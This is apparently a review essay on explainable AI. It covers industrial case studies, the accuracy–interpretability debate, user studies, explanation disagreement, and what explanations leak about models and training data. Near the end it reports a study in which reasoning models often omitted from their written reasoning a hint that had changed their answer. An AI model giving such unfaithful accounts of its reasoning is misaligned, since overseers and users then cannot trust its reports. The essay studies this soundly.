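When a network mistakes one scene for another, the objects its neurons detected should therefore fit the wrong label better than the right one. Guan and colleagues tested this by measuring the fit in three ways and counting how often the wrong label fit better.

| Objects expected in each scene | Larger share of expected objects found | Greater overall similarity | Relatively fewer unexpected objects |
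|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten objects for the scene | 42.5% | 42.4% | 18.7% |
| Broad list: objects in both ConceptNet and the scene's photographs | 78.0% | 72.1% | 87.4% |
| Narrow list: objects that distinguish the scene from others | 50.3% | 34.1% | 69.8% |
| ConceptSHAP, an earlier method | 51.9% | 50.9% | 43.2% |

Guessing between the two labels would score roughly 50%. The broad list scores much higher on every measure, so ConceptNet seems to help. But the narrow list, which also draws on ConceptNet, clearly beats guessing on only one measure. The quality of the explanation therefore depends a good deal on which list the researcher chooses before looking at the network.

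Even a good fit shows only a correlation between what the neurons detect and the network's output, so Guan and colleagues also switch off the neurons that respond most to a scene's expected objects and check whether the network still recognises the scene. This is a better test because it changes the supposed cause. They also report that building the expected objects into training improved performance by 26.7%. This supports using the graph in training, but it doesn't explain why the original network mislabelled the bedroom, because retraining produces a different network.

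The method can't yet be applied to the train example, because somebody has to outline the objects in a picture before the method can explain the network's decision about it, and images from a camera on a moving train don't come with outlines. Lécué acknowledged in the first version of his article that integrating meaning into a network's hidden units was an open challenge, and this work only partly meets it.

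### Flights, expenses, contracts and credit

Lécué's cases from Accenture mostly resemble the train example, in which a model predicts and a graph supplies context. The expenses system looks for abnormal claims by employees, such as an unusually expensive hotel room. It combines Accenture's travel records with DBpedia, Google's Knowledge Graph and a database of public events, so it can link the price of the room to a big conference that was filling the city's hotels that week. Lécué and Jiewen Wu described the system in the *Journal of Web Semantics* in 2017 and tested it on Accenture's data. According to AAAI, it covered more than 500 cities by the 2019 tutorial. The slides from a year later put the figure at more than 1,000 and described the application as live.

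This explains the price of the room rather than the model's decision to flag it, but the auditor needs to understand the price to decide whether to approve the claim. The auditor can also check independently whether there was a conference. The train driver is in a worse position, because the explanation depends on whether the boulder exists. The slides don't show how often the suggested event was the actual reason for the price, or whether auditors made better decisions with the system than without it.

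In the flight-delay case, an airline's in-house tool predicted whether a flight would be late with 53% accuracy, but it didn't estimate the length of the delay or give a reason. The 53% is hard to interpret without knowing how many flights were late. If four in five were on time, always predicting "on time" would be right 80% of the time. Nicholas McCarthy, Mohammad Karzand and Lécué presented a new predictor at AAAI in 2019. They used an LSTM, a type of neural network designed for sequences, and treated all of an aircraft's flights in a day as one sequence, so that a late arrival in the morning can affect the forecast for the evening. For small airlines with little data, they transferred what a model had learned from a larger airline.

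The paper by Lécué and colleagues is about forecasting flight delays in minutes. The system explains the delays in a separate step, by comparing the flight with similar past flights. This is a natural way to explain a delay to airline staff, but flights that look alike can be late for different reasons. Lécué and colleagues report no test of the comparisons, and no accuracy figure for the new system to compare with the 53%.

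The contract system was meant to predict which of Accenture's projects would lose revenue, recommend corrective action and explain why the action might help. The slides report 35,000 contracts a year and $34.1 billion in expected revenue, but not how much the system reduced revenue losses.

The credit case doesn't use a graph. Rory Mc Grath, Luca Costabello, Lécué and colleagues published it in 2018 as a paper on counterfactual explanations, which tell an applicant what would have had to differ for the model to decide otherwise. Their program looks for the smallest change to the application that reverses the decision. They made two additions to the existing method:

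- They applied it to accepted applications as well, where it shows how far the applicant's circumstances could worsen before the model would refuse.
- They weighted the features, so that the program prefers to change some rather than others. One set of weights reflects how important each feature is across all applicants, and another is based on similar applicants.

On a public dataset of applications for home-equity credit, the weights produced explanations with smaller changes than the standard method did. This is stronger evidence than the other Accenture cases offer, because it includes a comparison and uses data that other researchers can obtain. A counterfactual is also easy to verify, because anyone with access to the model can enter the changed application and see whether the answer changes. But Mc Grath and colleagues treated smaller explanations as more interpretable, and the 2020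 slides criticise judging explanations by size.

The slides describe the Thales XAI Platform as "first-of-its-kind". Lécué, Abeloos and colleagues had presented it in a two-page paper, *Thales XAI Platform* (2019), at a Semantic Web conference. The platform offers several kinds of explanation for users with different needs, including highlighted image regions, Shapley values, counterfactuals and knowledge graphs. The slides also describe cases on aircraft engines and cancer relapse, but give only the task and the technology, without results.

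### LinkedIn and Fiddler

The other team's cases contain more detail about everyday engineering. LinkedIn Recruiter ranks candidates when a recruiter searches for people to fill a job. Its models learn from recruiters' messages to candidates, and a positive reply counts as a success. LinkedIn had tried three kinds of model, and its engineers used a different explanation for each.

For boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, they looked at the overall importance of each feature. This helped them notice when a previously useful feature had stopped working, and decide whether they could drop any of the features measuring a candidate's activity over the last 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours. The second kind of model adds together three linear models, one for all users, one for the customer's contract and one for the individual recruiter, so explaining it needs no special method.

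The third kind was a neural network, which the engineers explained with integrated gradients. This method requires a baseline, and they couldn't find a neutral one. A software engineer may be an excellent result for one search and a useless one for a search for a forensic chemist, and many features, such as how well a profile matches the query, exist only in relation to a search. They therefore ran each search, ranked the candidates and used one of them as the baseline. It could be the last candidate, one at a fixed position, a random one, or one the user picked to ask why the system had ranked someone else higher. Letting the user pick avoids much of the arbitrariness because the baseline is then part of the user's question.

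One worked example in the slides compares two candidates and lists the contributions of ten features, whose names are hidden. The two largest contributions are −2.14 and +1.90, and all ten add up to about +0.27. A recruiter who saw only the top reason would see a large negative contribution, but not that another feature had nearly cancelled it or that the total was positive. Short lists of "top reasons" can therefore mislead even when every number in them is correct.

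The LinkedIn team concluded that integrated gradients "worked well for us", because the results were intuitive and completely accounted for the differences in score. The method guarantees the second property mathematically, so it is not really a finding. The engineers who built the system judged the results to be intuitive, and the slides don't show how they checked this.

Another LinkedIn team adapted LIME to explain predictions of which corporate customers would buy more. Their version, xLIME, fits one slope for decreases in a feature and another for increases, whereas LIME fits a single straight line. This separates what produced the current prediction from what could improve it. For example, a company may depend on the visits its careers page already gets but gain little from more of them. xLIME also draws its test cases from values near the customer's own that are common in the real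 data, so fewer of them are unrealistic. The team demonstrated xLIME on about 19,000 companies with 117 features each. Distinguishing increases from decreases is useful, but the slides contain no figures on whether salespeople who followed the advice sold more.

LinkedIn's engineers also built a tool for debugging search results and recommendations. It traces a request through the company's systems and lets an engineer alter the request, replay it and compare results. Altering an input and running the system again is the direct test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead of relying on attributions. The slides list six teams under this tool, including search, jobs and notifications, which suggests it was widely used inside the company by 2020.

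Fiddler's case is more of a product demonstration. Its software computes Shapley values for individual predictions, lets users try out changes to an application, and monitors whether incoming data has drifted from the training data. The main example is a hypothetical bank that refuses to raise a customer's credit limit. The lessons at the end are more informative. Fiddler's team found that explanations themselves need explaining, for instance through a good user interface, and that "we face engineering challenges as much as theoretical challenges". This is believable partly because it doesn't help sell anything. A company can't explain a prediction until it connects the explanation software to its own models and data.

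### One controlled test

Reports like these can show that a method runs on real data at a large company and that the engineers who use it find it helpful. Nobody observed comparable people working without explanations, so the reports can't show whether explanations improve decisions. The presenters also had reasons to choose successes, since some were selling the tools they showed and others had built them. The reports may still be accurate, but they probably leave out tools that engineers tried and abandoned.

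The slides do contain one randomised comparison, in an appendix. Geyik and Kenthapadi describe how LinkedIn changed Recruiter's rankings so that the top results would reflect the shares of women and men among all candidates who matched the search criteria. The program splits the candidates by gender, ranks each group by the model's scores, and merges the two lists in the desired proportions. LinkedIn ran a two-week A/B test, in which some users got the new version while others kept the old one.

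More than 95% of searches were representative by this standard, and business measures such as the number of messages recruiters sent and candidates accepted did not change significantly. The slides don't give the earlier share of representative searches, but Geyik, Stuart Ambler and Kenthapadi report in their 2019 paper on the system that the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled. These results are much better evidence than an engineer's impression, but they don't rule out a small loss in the business measures, since two weeks may be too short to detect one and the slides give no margin of error.

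However, this is evidence about fairness, and the method involves no explanation. The program reorders the list after the model has produced its scores, and the team saw it as an advantage that this works with any model. They could correct the outcome without knowing why the model had ranked more men, or more women, near the top.

The same design could have tested the explanations. LinkedIn could have shown half its recruiters why each candidate ranked where they did, and compared the replies the two groups received. Thales could have given some operators the sentence about the boulder and others only the camera picture, and included cases where the detector was wrong. Lécué and colleagues report no such trial.

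There is also little evidence of lasting use. LinkedIn extended the fairness-aware ranking to all Recruiter users worldwide after the test, the only full rollout that the slides report. Accenture's expenses system was live in 2020, but it isn't clear for how long. The slides don't mention deployment of the flight-delay or contract systems. The 2024 patent shows that Thales still thought its method worth protecting four years after the tutorial, but it isn't evidence that Thales ran the method on trains.

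## The open problems they named and what later tests found

The 2020 tutorial closed with two slides of open problems. In 2023, Lécué and Guidotti joined 17 other researchers, most of them academics, in writing a much longer list, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic et al., 2023). They call it a manifesto. It sets out 27 problems in nine groups and appeared in a journal in 2024.

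| Problem on the 2020 slides | In the manifesto |
|---|---|
| No standard interface to models, so explanation software is hard to plug in | Not listed |
| Needs that differ by user and by problem | Kept, and divided into stakeholders, domains and goals |
| Trade-offs among explainability, performance, fairness and privacy | Not listed as a problem of its own |
| Actionable explanations | Kept, and tied to finding causes |
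| Explaining a model while keeping it secret | Not listed |
| Robustness | Kept |
| Contextual explanations in conversation | Not listed, though explaining language models is |
| Tools for the whole life of a model | Not listed |
| Evaluation with people | Kept, as three problems |

The last row comes from an earlier slide, where Lecue and colleagues call evaluation with people "essential" but "too often based on size".

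Most of the missing problems concern engineering or business. A company that sells explanation software needs a standard way to connect it to its customers' models, and those customers don't want to hand over their models. University researchers have less reason to worry about either issue. The omissions probably reflect who wrote the list, and aren't evidence that anyone had solved the problems.

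The manifesto adds language models, the misuse of explanations and their effects on society. For example, an employer could discriminate against applicants and hide it with barely plausible explanations. Longo and colleagues also point out that an explanation can correctly describe how a system reached an illegal decision, so people need a way to contest decisions as well as understand them.

The most useful problem Longo and colleagues add is falsifiability. They observe that researchers have no clear criteria for when an explanation is wrong, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a bad one. Some of their proposed solutions are less convincing. Because user studies are often small and unrepresentative, they suggest adding "virtual participants" simulated by AI. But researchers would first have to show that simulated people respond to explanations as real people do, which would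 require the same kind of user study the simulation is meant to supplement.

### Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

One 2020 slide, headed "Accuracy vs. Explainability", arranges families of models from neural networks to decision trees and linear models, but gives no measurements. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, had attacked the idea behind such charts in 2019, arguing that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. The presenters must have known her work, since the same deck teaches two methods she helped develop.

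Rudin and her co-authors restated the case in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which rejects as false the choice between an accurate black box and a less accurate interpretable model. They discuss a familiar thought experiment in which a patient must choose between an accurate robot surgeon that nobody understands and a less accurate human surgeon. They answer that building an interpretable robot surgeon would remove the choice, which is true but doesn't help a patient who needs surgery before one exists.

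Their claim is stronger for tabular data (rows and columns, such as loan records), where they say most algorithms are about equally accurate. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites older evidence from David Hand, who found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The rest could still be worth a lot of money to a lender. Despite the criticism, a version of the chart still appears in the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025).

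Much of the recent evidence concerns generalised additive models, which learn a curve for each feature and add up the scores read off the curves. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a popular version, can also learn surfaces for pairs of features. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) credit Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, with strong evidence against a trade-off between performance and interpretability. Mathias Kraus, a co-author of the 2024 paper, had developed one of the models that did well in it, so independent confirmation would be welcome.

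Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets, but only with each other, so their results don't show how these methods perform against uninterpretable ones. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into classes, as a lender does when it accepts or refuses an application.

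Two other papers do include black boxes. The interpretable neural network in *XNNTab* (2025) matched XGBoost, a widely used black box made of boosted trees, on two datasets and scored slightly lower on three. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran 16 models on 51 datasets and found that combining several kinds of model gave the best results. Nobody can interpret such a combination directly, so the highest accuracy on tabular data still seems to require a black box, though the difference in accuracy may be too small to matter for many purposes.

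How much accuracy a simpler model loses also depends on the data. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, reports results for several additive models, including a new one. The simpler models were much worse at predicting bicycle rentals. Plain linear regression had an error of 141.9, an EBM with single-feature curves 99.8, and an EBM with pairs 49.4. On a diabetes dataset, plain logistic regression did about as well as any of the additive models. All of them had an AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, between 0.82 and 0.84.

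### Are the interpretable models interpretable?

Koike mainly objects that an EBM's curves and surfaces are often too irregular to check against expert knowledge. The proposed alternative, BAM, adds up a few smooth hills and valleys, each covering two features. In an example about survival on the *Titanic*, three of these contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097 for one passenger. The −2.012 largely determines the total, which is about −1.92 after adding a constant of −0.010 and corresponds to a 13% chance of survival. On the bicycle data, however, BAM's error was 66.0, a third higher than the error of the EBM with pairs.

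Lécué and his colleagues at J.P. Morgan raised a similar doubt about a much simpler model. The tutorials had presented logistic regression as interpretable. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, show why its weights are hard to use. Suppose Alice has a 10% risk of default and Bob 25%, and the model calls anyone at 50% or above high-risk. Both are told that a certain feature has a weight of 1.61. To find out what happens if the feature rises by one unit, they have to go through several steps:

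1. Raise *e* to the power 1.61, which gives 5. The odds of default are therefore multiplied by 5.
2. Convert the risks to odds. Alice's are 1 to 9 and Bob's are 1 to 3.
3. Multiply by 5, which gives 5 to 9 for Alice and 5 to 3 for Bob.
4. Convert back to probabilities. Alice's risk is now 5/14, or 36%, and Bob's is 5/8, or 63%.

The same weight adds 26 percentage points for Alice and 38 for Bob, and only Bob becomes high-risk. Dervovic and colleagues propose replacing the model's S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1. Dividing each weight by about 5.2 then gives the change in probability, which for this feature is 31 percentage points for any applicant.

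They tested the idea on AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm and analysed answers from 36 of them. Participants saw the weights of small two-feature models and had to predict how changing one feature would affect the output. They predicted the direction of the change correctly 3 to 16 percentage points more often with the straight-line model than with the logistic model, and its size 23 to 50 points more often. Thirteen people found the straight-line model easiest to use and one preferred the logistic model, but most chose neither.

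The participants weren't told what kind of model it was, so they had no particular reason to convert anything into odds. An expert who knew it was a logistic model could have calculated the answers. The study therefore shows that the weights mislead people who receive them without instructions, and a rejected applicant is in roughly that position.

The straight line reduces accuracy only slightly as measured by AUC. On credit and bankruptcy data, it lowered AUC by at most 0.003, and the best straight-line model was 0.013 below XGBoost. But it turns every risk below about 7% into 0 and every risk above about 93% into 1. On loan data from Lending Club, this happened to around 80% of predictions from the more accurate versions, so a lender that charges riskier customers more interest could hardly use those versions.

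### Do explanations help people decide?

The presenters' complaint about evaluation was justified. Longo and colleagues cite a survey of 127 works on counterfactual explanations, only 36 of which included an evaluation with people. A model's size does matter for some purposes. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people linear models with two or eight features. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings also made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

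The best recent summary is Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), which combined results from 27 articles. In a comparison covering 4,589 participants, people who received AI advice with an explanation did better than people who had no help. The advice alone could account for that improvement, so Haag also compared advice with and without explanations, using data from 7,706 participants, and found that explanations added only a small gain.

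Even that gain may be overstated, because studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation, whether a feature attribution, a counterfactual or a set of similar examples, made no significant difference. Results varied a good deal between studies, with some finding clear benefits and others finding that explanations made decisions worse.

One reason for the harm is that a convincing explanation can lead people to accept a model's mistake. Longo and colleagues describe this as part of a "white-box paradox", in which a poor explanation can also lead people to reject correct advice.

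Showing users how confident the model is may help them as much as an explanation does. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which explanations did not significantly improve performance compared with showing confidence alone. The form of an explanation may also matter. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), written explanations improved users' performance and visual ones did not. This is compatible with Haag's result, because an attribution or a counterfactual can be presented in writing or visually.

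### Getting the same explanation twice

The 2020 slides use "robustness" to mean that an explanation should withstand failures in the rest of the system, especially where several machine-learning components interact. Later research has mostly examined the narrower question of whether a prediction gets the same explanation each time.

The explanation for a prediction often depends on the method used to produce it. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named this the "disagreement problem" in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They compared the features that different methods ranked highest, including their order and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Popular methods often disagreed, and practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. Wilson (2025), in *Explainable AI in Finance*, warns that this lets a company pick whichever method hides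 a bias or satisfies a regulator. According to Longo and colleagues, results from LIME and SHAP can also change with the range of inputs that the software is set to try.

Retraining a model can also make its explanations unstable, as Caraker and colleagues found with correlated features. But stability isn't always desirable. Longo and colleagues note that an explanation can be robust only if the model is. If a credit score drops sharply when an applicant's income rises by one euro, a faithful explanation has to change sharply too, and a stable one would hide a fault in the model.

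Interpretable models avoid disagreement between explanation methods, because the contributions they display are the ones they add up to make the prediction. Their explanations can still vary between training runs, however. Koike found that BAM's training was sensitive to its random starting point, and so trained each model ten times and kept the one that best fitted the training data. Another run might have selected different pairs of features and given a customer different reasons, which would still have accurately described the model from that run.

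Lécué has since worked on a related problem called "multiplicity", in which models that perform equally well make different predictions about the same case. ML Anthology lists papers he co-wrote on it from 2024 and 2025. If a bank's model rejects a loan applicant whom an equally good model would accept, the applicant may care more about why the bank chose that model than about which factors led to the rejection.

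### What explanations give away

The conflict with secrecy is easy to see in a simple model. In logistic regression, the gradient for a feature equals p(1 − p) times its weight, where p is the predicted probability. If a lender told Alice that her risk was 0.1 and the gradient 0.145, she could divide 0.145 by 0.09 to recover the weight of 1.61. With the gradients for all the features, she could recover every weight in the model from a single decision. A neural network would be much harder to copy, but explanations can also reveal information about the people in its training data. Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick showed in 2021 that gradient-based explanations can help an attacker work out whether a person's record was used in training. Wilson lists the disclosure of personal and financial data among the risks of detailed explanations in finance.

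### Explanations in conversation

When the presenters listed conversation as an open problem, few people had used a chatbot that could discuss a prediction at length. Language models now make this easy. They can describe how another model works or explain their own answers, but these are different tasks.

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, tested the first use. They trained an EBM to predict hourly bicycle rentals but deliberately gave it too little data, so it made visible mistakes such as predicting more rentals in strong winds. All 42 participants saw the model's curves. The model was badly wrong on half the practice examples, and participants learned the correct answer after each guess. During practice, one group could ask a chatbot about the model, while the other had a written list of questions and answers. Neither group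 had this help in the test that followed.

Participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model's. They correctly answered 48% of questions about how the model worked (guessing would have scored 20%) and 33% of questions about where it went wrong (17% by guessing). The chatbot made no detectable difference, but the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and participants didn't use either kind of help much.

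It also can't show that the curves helped, because every participant saw them. Participants could have relied on their own knowledge that fewer people cycle in a gale, or learned from the feedback during practice when to distrust the model. A third group with the predictions and feedback but no curves would have separated these effects.

The chatbot in this study could query the EBM, so anyone could check its statements against the curves. No such record exists when a language model explains its own answer, but researchers can test the explanation by adding a known influence on the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned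 the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Both models are now several generations old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The test covers reasoning the models wrote before answering, which may differ from an explanation given to a customer afterwards. Still, in most of these cases, reading the reasoning would not have revealed what changed the answer, even if the rest of it sounded sensible.

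Longo and colleagues put more hope in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reconstruct the calculations inside a network. In 2023 they called its results promising for small models and toy problems but left open whether it would work for large models. Lécué's later papers also examine language models from the outside instead of relying on what the models write about themselves. One from 2024 explains a model's classification of a text using the predictions the model would have made partway through.
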